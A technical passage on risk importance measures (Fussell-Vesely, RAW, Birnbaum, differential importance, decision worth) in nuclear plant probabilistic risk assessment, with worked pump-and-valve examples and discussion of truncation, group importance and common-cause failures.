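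A table in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* (1984), to which Vesely contributed, shows the differences between plants. It gives the share of core melt frequency from each type of accident in eleven PRAs. One type starts with a small leak of reactor coolant, and the plant then fails to remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing for days after shutdown. The share from these accidents works like an FV for the whole accident type, so it also gives a risk reduction worth.

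| Reactor | Share of core melt frequency | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah | 67% | 3.0 |
| Indian Point 3 | 43% | 1.8 |
| Surry | 20% | 1.3 |
| Indian Point 2 | 3% | 1.03 |
| Peach Bottom | 1% | 1.01 |

Better long-term cooling after a small leak could have removed two thirds of the core melt frequency at Sequoyah and almost none at Peach Bottom. Some of the difference comes from the methods used, and the NRC advised extreme caution in comparing numbers from different PRAs. Method is a weaker explanation for differences between the two Indian Point reactors, which share a site and were covered by one study. A manager at Indian Point 2 who followed Indian Point 3's priorities would have spent money on an accident type that contributed 3 percent.

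The choice of top event mattered as much as the choice of measure. In some accidents, high-pressure reactor coolant breaks into a low-pressure pipe outside the containment, which gives radioactivity a direct path to the environment. At Indian Point 3, this type of accident ranked fifteenth by its contribution to core melt and first by its contribution to significant releases. At Indian Point 2, an earthquake that breaks the containment directly ranked twenty-first for core melt and first for releases. The NRC concluded that a strategy aimed at core melt frequency would probably lead to different actions from one aimed at public health. An owner who mainly wants to avoid losing the reactor and a regulator who mainly wants to protect people nearby could both use risk reduction worth correctly and still disagree about which improvements to make.

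### Risk removed per dollar

None of the measures includes cost. A component can have the highest FV in the plant because nobody has found an affordable way to improve it. Comparing purchases requires the size of the improvement each one would achieve and its price:

Risk removed per dollar = Birnbaum importance × drop in failure probability ÷ cost

Multiplying the first two factors gives the reduction in risk. The result is exact for a drop of any size in a component's failure probability, because risk is linear in that probability. An analyst who has only FV can calculate the same reduction with the formula for fractional cuts.

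The following costs are invented, and each covers twenty years of operation. The manager can fit a better valve, replace pump A with a better model, or service pump B more often.

| Purchase | Failure probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk removed | Invented cost | Risk removed per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better valve V | 0.00001 to 0.000002 | 1 | 0.000008 | $400,000 | 0.000002 |
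| New pump A | 0.01 to 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | $500,000 | 0.00002 |
| More service for pump B | 0.02 to 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | $50,000 | 0.00008 |

Pump B is the best purchase, removing four times as much risk per dollar as a new pump A and forty times as much as a better valve, even though it ranks last on both Birnbaum importance and RAW and the valve ranks first. FV is equal for the two pumps and lower for the valve, so ranking by FV correctly puts the pumps ahead of the valve but doesn't help the manager choose between them. The difference in risk removed per dollar between the two pumps comes entirely from their prices and how much improvement each price buys.

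The rule can mislead when purchases are large compared with the budget. With $500,000 to spend, a manager who works down the list by value for money buys the service for pump B first. That leaves $450,000, which is too little for a new pump A but enough for the valve, and the two purchases together remove 0.000048. Buying the new pump A instead would have removed 0.0001. When only a few large items are on offer, comparing whole packages of purchases is safer, especially since the combined risk reduction from two purchases does not always equal the sum of their separate reductions.

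Ranking the purchases also doesn't settle how many to make. If the plant needs cooling once in ten years, it will need it about twice in the twenty years the costs cover. More service for pump B then prevents 0.00008 cooling failures on average, at $625 million per failure prevented. The figure is $2.5 billion for the new pump A and $25 billion for the better valve. Whether any of these is worth paying depends on the harm a cooling failure would do, which is not in the model. The NRC's training manual handles this by setting a standard first. Among the changes that achieve acceptable safety, it treats the one with the most improvement for the least cost as the most cost-effective.

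NRC staff ranked more than 200 generic safety issues, which affect many plants, by priority using both a value-cost ratio and the reduction in risk. Using both is sensible because the ratio alone can favor a cheap but trivial fix, while the reduction alone can favor a large project with a poor return.

Owners can also use the calculation to find spending that would barely improve safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC drew up a list of changes for existing plants. Consumers Power, the owner of the small Big Rock Point plant in Michigan, used a PRA to find out which of them would affect the risk there. According to the NRC, the company saved more than $45 million by negotiating exemptions on seven issues where the changes would not have lowered the risk significantly. It also used the PRA to identify other changes the plant needed. A PRA of Arkansas Nuclear One led to a recommendation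 to stagger the quarterly tests of the station batteries, which makes it less likely that one mistake disables several of them. Changing a test schedule costs so little that it can be worthwhile even if it reduces risk only slightly.

George and O'Connell (1985), in *Importance and Sensitivity of Parameters Affecting the Zion Seismic Risk*, applied a form of the budget rule to earthquake risk at the Zion plant in Illinois. They first used FV and event probabilities to screen out inputs that hardly affected the risk. They then calculated how fast the risk changed with each remaining input, which extends Birnbaum importance to quantities such as pipe strength. Finally, they estimated how far the same effort would shift each input and ranked the inputs by the resulting change in risk. Because the efforts were equal, they did not have to divide by cost.

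Soil properties ranked first, followed by the layout of the pipes between buildings and the strength of the piping in general. The roof over a pump enclosure ranked fourth because the model assumed that its collapse would disable all six service water pumps. The chance that the reactor building's base slab would lift off the soil ranked fifth.

The high rank of piping in general surprised George and O'Connell, since earlier studies had found that only a few pipes mattered. One reason was that the model used a single strength curve for all the piping, so changing it strengthened every pipe at once. Doing this in practice might cost far more than the effort assumed. The top entry also needs care because the ranking covered research as well as physical modifications, and better soil measurements would improve the risk estimate without strengthening the ground. George and O'Connell warned that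 the results were not recommendations and that analysts should repeat the ranking once anyone planned actual modifications.

### Why analysts read measures in pairs

Plant operators usually have to decide what to improve and what to protect at the same time, and no single measure ranks components for both. Analysts therefore use two together, commonly FV and RAW, because pairing FV with RRW, or RAW with Birnbaum importance, would add little information.

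| | Low RAW | High RAW |
|---|---|---|
| **High FV** | Improve | Improve and protect |
| **Low FV** | Consider spending less | Protect |

Dividing components this way requires a boundary on each measure. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear regulator, illustrate the method with boundaries of 0.01 for FV and 100 for RAW, which they describe as arbitrary. Valve V is above both boundaries, so it would belong to the high-risk group. The pumps are above only the FV boundary and would belong to the medium-risk group, although their cut set accounts for twenty times as much of the risk as the valve.

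Laitonen and Niemelä argue for a different pair, Birnbaum importance with failure probability. They plot failure probability on the horizontal axis and Birnbaum importance on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Multiplying the two gives the risk from cut sets containing the component, so components that carry the same risk lie on the same diagonal line. A component moves left when it becomes more reliable and down when the rest of the system becomes better able to tolerate its failure.

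The comparison of the two pairs of measures starts with the version of the pipe, valve and pump system that has a second pump and valve in parallel. In this version, the pipe's RAW is about a hundred times that of the second pump and nine hundred times that of the first. On the other pair's plot, the pipe and both pumps lie on practically the same diagonal, each carrying a risk of about 0.00001. A manager looking at RAW might therefore conclude that the pipe was the main problem, although the pumps carry about the same risk.

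They then made the pipe ten times as reliable, which lowered the system's failure probability from 0.0000211 to 0.0000121. The original valve had not changed, but its FV rose from 0.0052 to 0.0091 and its RAW from 53 to 92, almost enough to move it from the low-risk group to the high-risk one. Finally, they made the second pump ten times as reliable, which lowered the system's failure probability to 0.000003 and raised that pump's RAW from 834 to 3,345. With boundaries of 0.1 for FV and 1,000 for RAW, the improved pump would move from medium risk to high, and the unchanged valve next to it would move from low to high. On the plot of Birnbaum importance against failure probability, that valve does not move during the last two upgrades.

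This is a strong argument against reading a rise in RAW or FV as a sign that something has become more dangerous. It is a weaker argument for replacing RAW and FV with the absolute pair, since both pairs contain the same information once the baseline risk is known. An analyst can recover a component's failure probability by dividing its FV by RAW − 1 + FV, which gives 0.01 for pump A. The pairs differ in which changes they make easy to see. After all the upgrades, the second pump accounts for a third of the remaining risk, and a manager deciding where to spend next may want to know that. The absolute pair is better for tracking a plant over the years or comparing two designs, because a component's position changes only when something relevant to it has changed. Laitonen and Niemelä acknowledge a limitation of the absolute pair, which is that initiating events do not belong on the same plot.

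### A better part or a backup

The two directions on that plot correspond to two ways of spending money on a weak component. One is to improve the component through testing, maintenance or redesign, and the other is to leave it unchanged and add a backup that can take over when it fails. Vrbanić and colleagues compare them on a system with a single component that fails one time in ten, so its RAW is 10. Making the component fail half as often cuts the system's failure probability to 0.05, and so does adding a backup that works only half the time.

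The total risk is the same under both strategies, but the component's RAW doubles to 20 under the first and remains 10 under the second. In a second example, the component works in series with another, and each fails once in a hundred demands. Improving the component enough to lower the risk from 0.02 to 0.015 raises its RAW from 50 to 67. Adding a backup that works half the time lowers the risk by the same amount but reduces the RAW to 34. Vrbanić and colleagues take the higher values as a sign of an unbalanced plant that relies too heavily on one component remaining reliable.

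The concern is sound, although RAW is an awkward way to show it. In the single-component system, improving the component doubles its RAW only because the baseline risk halves, and a failure is exactly as harmful as before. Adding the backup makes a failure half as harmful but leaves RAW unchanged. Birnbaum importance shows the difference directly, since it stays at 1 with the better component and falls to 0.5 with the backup.

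Similarly, halving valve V's failure probability reduces risk by 0.000005, and so does adding a bypass that opens only half the time. The budget rule covers the bypass too if the analyst treats the valve and its bypass as one component that fails with probability 0.00001 × 0.5. At equal prices, the two purchases rank equally under the rule. But if a crew later has to take the valve out of service, the plant with the better valve has no cooling, while the plant with the bypass still has about an even chance of cooling. A manager who doubts the figure of 0.00001 has another reason to prefer the bypass, because it halves the added risk if the valve turns out to be much worse than the model assumes.

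Vrbanić and colleagues left common-cause failures out of their examples and expected that including them would only strengthen the case for backups. That holds for a backup of a different kind, but a second valve of the same make could stick for the same reason as the first, in which case the risk would fall by less than calculated. Better testing or maintenance is usually cheaper than a backup, which can be expensive. But a backup that only has to work half the time need not be built to the highest standard. Vrbanić and colleagues suggest that a plant may sometimes find it easier to bring in movable equipment that meets relaxed requirements than to demonstrate that better testing and maintenance have achieved the same reduction in risk.

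## Ranking groups of components and planned changes

Each measure described so far assesses a change to one component while the others stay the same. Plant decisions often affect many components at once. A new maintenance contract may cover every pump, and a cut in testing may affect hundreds of valves. Adding up the components' individual importances can then greatly overestimate or underestimate their combined importance.

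The pumps' FV values add up to 1.90, twice their joint share of the risk. Their separate RAW values, 95 and 48, understate their joint effect, since losing both pumps raises the risk by a factor of about 4,762, as much as losing the valve.

The mismatch arises because the probability of the cut set {A, B} is a product. If A's failure probability changes by x and B's by y, then

Change in risk = 0.02 × x + 0.01 × y + x × y

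The first two terms are the separate effects of the pumps, each a pump's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the change in its failure probability. The third term appears only when both probabilities change.

| Change | Pump A alone | Pump B alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the failure probability | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.0002 | −0.00015 |
| Raise it tenfold | +0.0018 | +0.0018 | +0.0036 | +0.0198 |
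| Lose the pump | +0.0198 | +0.0098 | +0.0296 | +0.9998 |

When components back one another up, importance measures calculated for one component at a time overstate the benefit of improving them all and understate the harm of neglecting them all. Understating the harm is more dangerous because plants use the rankings to decide which equipment can receive less attention.

The error grows with more backups. Suppose another safety function has four pumps, any one of which is enough. Each pump fails once in a hundred demands. Without common-cause failures, all four fail together with a probability of 0.00000001. If the plant's baseline risk is 0.00001, nearly all of it from other causes, each pump has an FV of 0.001 and a RAW of 1.1, so all four look negligible. A tenfold rise in one pump's failure probability adds 0.9 percent to the risk, but the same rise in all four multiplies the risk by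 11. The NRC's advisory committee listed this problem first among the limitations of importance measures in its 2000 letter.

### Total loss and gradual wear

RAW also describes total loss, not the gradual wear that a reduction in care would cause. If a component's failure probability is multiplied by k and nothing else changes, the risk is multiplied by

1 + (k − 1) × FV

A tenfold rise in failure probability multiplies the risk by 9.6 for either pump and by 1.4 for the valve. RAW ranks the valve above the pumps because it raises every failure probability to 1, which is a hundredfold rise for pump A and a hundred-thousandfold rise for the valve. The valve would have to become 181 times as likely to fail to increase the risk as much as a tenfold rise in pump A's failure probability.

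RAW is better suited to equipment that is already out of service. *Importance measures in risk‐informed decision making* (2011) recommends it for deciding which failed components to repair first and whether a planned outage is acceptable. It also defines RAW for several simultaneous failures. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) quotes a 1998 comment by Vesely that a component's RAW gives the importance of "an existing condition", such as the component being down. In Vesely's view, the analyst must also adjust the model for whatever else that condition involves. For example, if a crew must close a shared pipe to repair pump A, setting only A's failure probability to 1 understates the risk during the repair.

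### Rankings that shift after an improvement

Rankings also change once a manager acts on them. Reducing pump B's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the baseline risk from 0.00021 to 0.00011.

| Component | RAW before | RAW after | FV before | FV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V | 4,762 | 9,091 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| Pump A | 95 | 91 | 0.952 | 0.909 |
| Pump B | 48 | 91 | 0.952 | 0.909 |

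B's own RAW nearly doubles because the baseline has almost halved, as happened with the improved pump in the pipe, valve and pump system.

Laitonen and Niemelä point out that safety classification can cause such shifts, since one of its aims may be to make important components more reliable through extra tests and inspections. When analysts update the model with the better failure data, the classification may change again. A component that entered the high-risk group because of its RAW would tend to stay there, even if the extra tests made it much more reliable.

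The work on B also reduces the benefit of improving A. Halving pump A's failure probability would have removed 0.0001 of risk before that work, but removes only 0.00005 after it. A manager with a list of improvements should therefore recalculate the ranking after each one.

### Recalculating the whole change

In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group. They also concluded that some common importance measures are unrealistic measures of sensitivity.

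The NRC takes a similar position in *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018), which covers license changes that a plant's owner supports with risk estimates. According to the guide, sensitivity studies or better calculation can resolve most technical problems with importance measures. The guide separately lists two other problems: rankings apply to individual contributors, not to sets of them, and they do not necessarily correspond to the changes in risk that a proposal would cause. The NRC therefore considers it most appropriate to put the whole proposal into the model and recalculate CDF and LERF.

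That answer is hard to improve on when the analyst knows the new failure probabilities. When they are unknown, the NRC accepts importance measures as one input to sorting the equipment, but the owner must still show that the cumulative effect of the change is acceptable.

One way to do this is to reverse the calculation and find how much deterioration the plant could tolerate. In the two-pump system, the risk doubles if pump A's failure probability alone rises by 105 percent, or if both pumps' failure probabilities rise by 43 percent. Even if maintenance staff cannot predict the effect of fewer tests, they may be able to judge whether it could raise both failure probabilities by as much as 43 percent.

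In the guide, the NRC also objects to using the same importance cutoffs at every plant. An FV of 0.005 represents ten times as much risk at a plant with a CDF of 0.0001 per year as at one with a CDF of 0.00001. The NRC wants plant owners to relate their cutoffs to the baseline CDF and LERF, and to account for everything in a category changing at once.

### Measuring a group directly

The other reply to the critics is to calculate importance for the group itself. A group's FV is the share of risk from cut sets that contain at least one member, with each cut set counted once. Its RAW is the risk with every member failed, divided by the baseline risk. For the two pumps as a group, FV is 0.95 and RAW is 4,762.

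Borgonovo gives rules for the simplest cases. If a group's members are inputs to the same AND gate, as the pumps are, the group's FV equals each member's FV. If they are inputs to the same OR gate, the group's FV is the sum of theirs, and its RAW equals each member's RAW.

The OR rule matters even for a single component, because a model may divide one pump's failure into several basic events. Suppose pump A fails to start with probability 0.006 and stops after starting with probability 0.004. The two basic events have FVs of 0.57 and 0.38, which add up to the pump's 0.95, but each has the pump's full RAW of 95. A plant that applied an FV cutoff to basic events could miss a pump only because an analyst had described its failures in more detail. Cheok and colleagues, whom Borgonovo quotes, address this by grouping all the basic events for the failure modes that the application affects.

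Group FV only requires adding up a list of cut sets, but group RAW requires solving the model again. Just changing the members' probabilities to 1 can give impossible results. With the valve and both pumps set to 1, the two cut sets add up to a risk of 2 and a RAW of 9,524, twice the possible maximum. The analyst has to set the failures to true in the model's logic and simplify the cut sets before calculating.

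Borgonovo, following Cheok and colleagues, says that Birnbaum importance has no group version because it is a slope, which describes the effect of changing one probability at a time. An analyst can still subtract the risk with every member working from the risk with every member failed, which gives 0.99999 for the pumps. That difference describes the effect of losing the whole group, but multiplying it by a small change in failure probability doesn't predict the resulting change in risk.

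Deciding what belongs to a group can also be difficult. The NRC's guide considers a plant with two divisions, each with its own main safety equipment and its own support systems, such as power or cooling. The plant can lose the safety function if the support system fails in division A and the main equipment fails in division B. A measure that considers only failure of the support system in both divisions would miss this combination. The guide notes that no definition of group importance is widely accepted.

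Even correct importance values can lead to a poor choice of what to protect. In the two-pump system, choosing components with an FV above 0.5 includes both pumps but omits the valve, while choosing those with a RAW above 1,000 includes only the valve. Keeping either group in perfect condition would not guarantee cooling. *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares importance measures with top event prevention analysis, which starts with sets of components that can prevent the top event by working together. Here these sets are {V, A} and {V, B}. Protecting V and A would ensure cooling, and protecting B as well would provide a second way to do so. The NRC's advisory committee reported that some plant owners were using this method instead of importance measures, and the committee thought it might do more to preserve several layers of protection.

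Analysts might also estimate group importance by simulation. In work they describe as preliminary, Borgonovo and Smith estimate several importance measures from one set of simulated histories, whereas the direct method runs a new set for each component. In their system of two pumps and two valves, 50,000 histories gave estimates within 10 percent of the exact values, and 500,000 gave estimates within 3 percent. An analyst could estimate a group's RAW in the same way by selecting the histories in which every member failed, but few histories would qualify. The first valve failed in 2,330 of the 50,000, but at the stated failure probabilities both valves would fail together in only about 110. A real plant's components are much more reliable, so a group of four might never fail together in a simulation of practical length.

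Other recent proposals change the outcome that the measures describe. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet*, account for when an accident's consequences occur and how severe they are. Kim and Lee's burden measure (2026) counts near misses. Its version of RAW still assumes that one component fails at a time, so it adds detail about accidents but does not solve the problem of ranking groups.

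### Differential importance

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, designed a measure for proposals that affect several basic events. Differential importance is the share of a small overall change in risk that comes from one component:

Differential importance = (Birnbaum importance × change in p) ÷ (sum of these products for all components)

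The shares add up to 1, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. To calculate them, the analyst must specify how each failure probability will change. If all of them change by the same absolute amount, the shares are proportional to Birnbaum importance. The three Birnbaum values add up to 1.03, so the valve's share is 1 ÷ 1.03 = 0.97. If all the failure probabilities change by the same proportion, the shares are proportional to FV. The three FV values add up to 1.95, so the valve's share is 0.048 ÷ 1.95 = 0.02.

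The analyst can also calculate the effect of a specific planned change. If a longer interval between services raised the valve's failure probability by 50 percent and each pump's by 5 percent, the valve would add 0.000005 to the risk and each pump would add 0.00001.

| Change in failure probabilities | Valve V | Pump A | Pump B | Both pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute changes | 0.97 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
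| Equal proportional changes | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Valve up 50 percent, pumps up 5 percent | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The advantage over Birnbaum importance and FV is that an analyst can add the values for any group, or apply the measure to an input that several components share, such as a common failure rate. Borgonovo shows that this needs no further model runs. FV values are enough for proportional changes, and dividing each by the component's failure probability gives the right proportions for absolute changes.

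The values add up only because the measure leaves out the extra term that appears when both pumps change. This omission makes little difference when the changes are small. In the plan with longer service intervals, the separate effects add up to 0.000025 and the actual rise in risk is 0.0000255. But if all three failure probabilities rise tenfold, the separate effects add up to 0.0037 and the actual rise is 0.0199. Differential importance is therefore a good way to divide up the effect of a modest plan. For a large relaxation of requirements, or for the loss of a whole group, the analyst has to recalculate the risk.

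### Whether a component can change the decision

A component may account for a large share of the risk without affecting a decision. If a regulator licenses only designs whose risk is below a fixed limit, the manager of a rejected design wants to know which improvements could get it accepted. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, propose a measure for this called decision worth. They adapt it from value of information, which is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker first learned an uncertain fact. Here the fact is whether a particular component will fail.

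They treat rejecting a design as equivalent to accepting a risk exactly at the limit. Without the information, the decision-maker faces the smaller of R and the limit. With it, the decision-maker can choose again in each case:

Decision worth = min(R, limit) − p × min(R(failed), limit) − (1 − p) × min(R(working), limit)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values. Analysts already have every term, because R(failed) is R × RAW and R(working) is R ÷ RRW.

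| Limit | Decision on the present design | Valve V | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Reject | 0 | 0.000089 | 0.000088 |
| 0.0003 | Accept | 0.00001 | 0.000197 | 0.000194 |

With the stricter limit, the valve has a decision worth of zero despite its very large RAW, because even a perfect valve would leave a risk of 0.0002, twice the limit. Improving either pump could change the decision. Based on the straight line from the earlier calculations, pump A's failure probability would have to fall from 0.01 to 0.0045, or pump B's from 0.02 to 0.009.

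Borgonovo and Cillo applied the measure to a model, with 48 basic events, of a major coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. When they set the limit below the calculated risk, only the failure of the third pump had a decision worth above zero, although other events were also significant by RAW and RRW. The design could pass only if that pump were perfectly reliable. When they set the limit equal to the calculated risk, the ranking was close to the RRW ranking, but some events with modest RAW and RRW could also change the decision.

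A design may still be able to meet its risk limit when every event has a decision worth of zero, because these values consider improvements one at a time. With a limit of 0.000005, neither a perfect valve nor a perfect pump would be enough in the two-pump system, so all three components have a decision worth of zero. But lowering the valve's failure probability to 0.000002 and pump A's to 0.0001 would reduce the risk to 0.000004, which meets the limit. Borgonovo and Cillo therefore go too far when they conclude that no allocation of resources can save such a design and engineers must start again. They also define decision worth for groups, and a manager should check the group values before giving up on a design.

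According to *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith, 2018), the distinction between safety significance and decision significance depends on the stage of a project. Analysts use the same importance measures before and after a system is built, but during design they also need to know whether one component's success or failure could change the decision from acceptance to rejection.

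Decision worth is a difference in probability and leaves out cost. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) favor a value of information measured in money, which is how much it is worth a manager paying to remove the uncertainty about one input.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the valve's failure probability is 0.001 rather than 0.00001. A bypass that opens half the time costs $200,000, the plant will need cooling twice in its remaining life, and each cooling failure costs $1 billion. The bypass would save $1 million on average if the valve is bad and $10,000 if it is good, or $109,000 overall, so the manager would not buy it. A test that revealed the valve's true condition would change that decision one time in ten and save $800,000 after the cost of the bypass when it did. The manager should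 therefore pay no more than $80,000 for the test, which is the average value of the information.

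## Getting dependable values from a large model

Unlike the two-pump system, plant models are too large to check by hand. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), a paper on fault trees that change over time, the commercial program RiskSpectrum PSA can solve models with tens of thousands of basic events and hundreds of thousands of minimal cut sets. At that size, the ranking depends partly on how the software shortens the list of cut sets and adds them up, how the analyst models shared causes, and which values are used for uncertain failure probabilities. Changing any of these can move a component up or down the ranking even if the plant stays the same.

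### Cut sets below the cutoff

A large model has more cut sets than a computer can store, so the software drops those whose probability is below a chosen cutoff, a step called truncation. With a cutoff of 0.00005, it keeps the two-pump system's cut set {A, B}, at 0.0002, but drops {V}, at 0.00001. The valve is then in none of the remaining cut sets, so setting it to failed does not change the calculated risk. Its calculated RAW falls from 4,762 to 1 and its FV from 0.048 to 0, while each pump's FV rises from 0.952 to 1. The baseline risk falls by less than 5 percent, so an analyst who checked only the total could miss the error.

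Truncation tends to hide reliable components. A cut set's probability includes the failure probability of each member, so a very reliable component makes its own cut sets small, even if they would be large once it failed. Each dropped cut set can lower a component's calculated RAW by as much as

Missing RAW = cutoff ÷ (p × R)

If the cutoff is a hundred-thousandth of the baseline risk, the limit is 0.001 for pump A, which fails once in a hundred demands. It is 1 for a component as reliable as the valve and 10 for one that fails once in a million demands. The cutoff can also remove many of a component's cut sets at once.

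The usual advice for calculating FV is to set the cutoff five orders of magnitude below the baseline risk. This advice comes from the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), known as NEI 00-04, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry association. SSC stands for structures, systems and components. For a plant with a CDF of one in 100,000 per year, the cutoff is one in 10 billion per year. At that level, dropping a single cut set has almost no effect on any FV.

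Cut sets that are negligible individually can matter together if enough of them are dropped. Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* gives the example of a model that keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and ignores a million with a probability of one in 100 billion each. The ignored cut sets carry ten times as much risk as the ones it keeps. A cutoff five orders of magnitude below the calculated total would fall exactly at their level, so the rule might not catch the error. NEI also calls for the total to have converged, which an analyst can check by lowering the cutoff until the total stops changing.

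Convergence is a weaker safeguard for RAW, as the valve example shows. Analysts can calculate RAW quickly by setting the component's probability to 1 in the stored list of cut sets from the baseline calculation, or more slowly by setting the component to failed in the fault trees and solving the model again. Solving again recovers the dropped cut sets that matter, because the component's small failure probability no longer reduces them. With the valve failed, its cut set has a probability of 1 and survives any cutoff. Dividing by the truncated baseline of 0.0002 gives a RAW of 5,000, which is 5 percent too high, whereas the stored list gave a RAW of 1.

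NEI makes the same distinction. If the analyst solves the model again for each component, truncation hardly affects RAW, and a cutoff of one in a billion per year is reasonable. If the analyst reuses stored cut sets, RAW may be too low even when the total has converged, and the plant's owner should justify omitting any component with a RAW above 2. Solving the model thousands of times is slow, but an analyst can start with components that are missing from the results or have a RAW of exactly 1 although the plant seems to need them.

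### Adding up without double counting

Truncation makes the calculated risk too low, while adding the cut set probabilities makes it too high. The error from adding was negligible in the two-pump system, but it grows when failures are likely or cut sets overlap. Epstein and Rauzy consider a system of six components that fails when any three of them fail, each with a probability of 0.1. Its 20 minimal cut sets each have a probability of 0.001, which gives a total of 0.02, while the true probability is 0.01585. The errors from truncation and adding can offset each other, so a total that looks right may contain both.

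A binary decision diagram avoids the double counting. It takes one basic event at a time and splits into two branches, depending on whether the event has happened. Each path ends as soon as the outcome is certain. For the two-pump system, the diagram can begin with the valve. If V has failed, cooling is lost, and this path has a probability of 0.00001. If V works, cooling is lost only when A and B have both failed, and this path has a probability of 0.99999 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000199998. The two paths cannot happen together, so the exact probability of losing cooling is the sum of their probabilities, 0.000209998.

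Setting a component to failed or working in the diagram also gives exact values of R(failed) and R(working), and therefore of Birnbaum importance, RAW and RRW. The diagram gives the fractional contribution as well, but the cut-set share still requires a list of cut sets. This has led to new labels. Bäckström and colleagues said in 2024 that RiskSpectrum planned to label the fractional contribution "FC/FV" and the old cut-set figure "FVH", with the H for "historical". An analyst comparing a new study with an old one should check which figure each reports.

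Epstein and Rauzy used diagrams to solve all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model and compared the results with those of the usual method. The usual method gave wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases. The errors affected the sequence frequencies more than the importance rankings. Epstein and Rauzy warned against drawing firm conclusions from one model, but their results show that analysts cannot assume the usual method's approximations are accurate.

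Diagrams can need enormous amounts of memory, so current software uses them selectively. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes how RiskSpectrum does this. The program builds a diagram from the listed cut sets that make up nearly all the risk. It estimates the rest with the min cut upper bound, which is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each cut set does not occur. If the diagram grows too big, the program moves more cut sets into the approximate part. The diagram corrects the double counting, but because it is built from the list, it can't restore cut sets that truncation has removed.

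Strong earthquakes are the hardest case. So many components are likely to fail that the probability of core damage, given the earthquake, may be 0.8 or higher, and approximations overestimate it. Some analysts set it to 1. That is safe as an estimate of risk but useless for ranking components, because no further failure can raise the probability, so every component has a RAW of 1 for that earthquake. The 2026 paper adds a step that groups many of the leftover cut sets into blocks and places the blocks inside the diagram. Bäckström and colleagues show algebraically why this reduces the overestimate, but they report no results from a plant model.

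A pessimistic estimate in one part of a model distorts the ranking of components elsewhere in it. Suppose an analyst adds a flood that stops all cooling and, to be cautious, gives it a probability of 0.002. The baseline risk rises to 0.00221, which lowers the valve's RAW from 4,762 to 452 and the pumps' FV from 0.95 to 0.09. When a pessimistic flooding estimate dominates the CDF, NEI recommends calculating importance twice, once with the whole model and once without the dominant contributor.

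### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the two pumps can also fail together from a shared cause, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on both, with a probability of 0.0005. This adds a third cut set and raises the baseline risk from 0.00021 to 0.00071.

| Basic event | FV without shared failure | FV with it | RAW without shared failure | RAW with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V fails | 0.048 | 0.014 | 4,762 | 1,408 |
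| Pump A fails on its own | 0.952 | 0.28 | 95 | 29 |
| Pump B fails on its own | 0.952 | 0.28 | 48 | 15 |
| Both pumps fail from the shared cause | – | 0.70 | – | 1,408 |

The shared failure accounts for 70 percent of the risk, and its RAW equals the valve's because either event alone stops the cooling. Pump A's RAW has fallen by more than two thirds because the baseline risk has grown.

Spending priorities also change. Halving pump A's own failure probability now removes 14 percent of the risk, while halving the shared failure's probability removes 35 percent. Buying a different make for the second pump, or having another crew service it, may therefore reduce risk more than buying a better pump. An analyst can find missing shared failures by looking for identical components whose joint failure is modeled only as the product of their separate probabilities. NEI asks analysts to consider adding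 a common-cause event for any component that has none.

Pump A's RAW of 29 applies only if a crew has switched A off for maintenance. After an unexplained failure of A, pump B is more likely to have failed too, so the analyst also has to raise the probability of the shared failure.

Pump A fails with a total probability of about 0.0105, of which 0.0005 comes from the shared cause. If pump A has failed, the probability that the shared cause was responsible is 0.0005 ÷ 0.0105, or 0.048, and the analyst has to use this figure instead of 0.0005. The same reasoning applies to any backups with a common weakness, including AI safeguards.

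| State of pump A | Probability of the shared failure | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off for maintenance | 0.0005 | 29 |
| Failed, cause unknown | 0.048 | 94 |
| Failed from the shared cause | 1 | 1,408 |

Standard software often calculates risk achievement worth (RAW) by setting a component's failure probability to 1 and leaving the others unchanged. Borgonovo and Smith explain in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* that this shortcut is correct only if failures are independent. In their example, three components back one another up, and when component 1 fails, the failure probability of component 2 rises from 2/7 to 3/7. The correct RAW for component 1 is 3, but the shortcut would give 2.

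Analysts have not settled which shared failures should change along with a component. If the software treats every event that can disable pump A as certain, it includes the shared failure that also disables pump B, and A's RAW becomes 1,408. An analyst should suspect this when one pump has the same RAW as the loss of both. A similar choice affects the calculated benefit of a perfect pump A. The fractional contribution is 0.28 if the analyst removes only A's own failures, and 0.99 if the analyst removes the shared failure too. When Bäckström and colleagues discussed the question in 2024, RiskSpectrum calculated the contribution of the component's own failures only. NEI adds the shared events to a component's FV but compares the RAW of those events with a separate, higher threshold.

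### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

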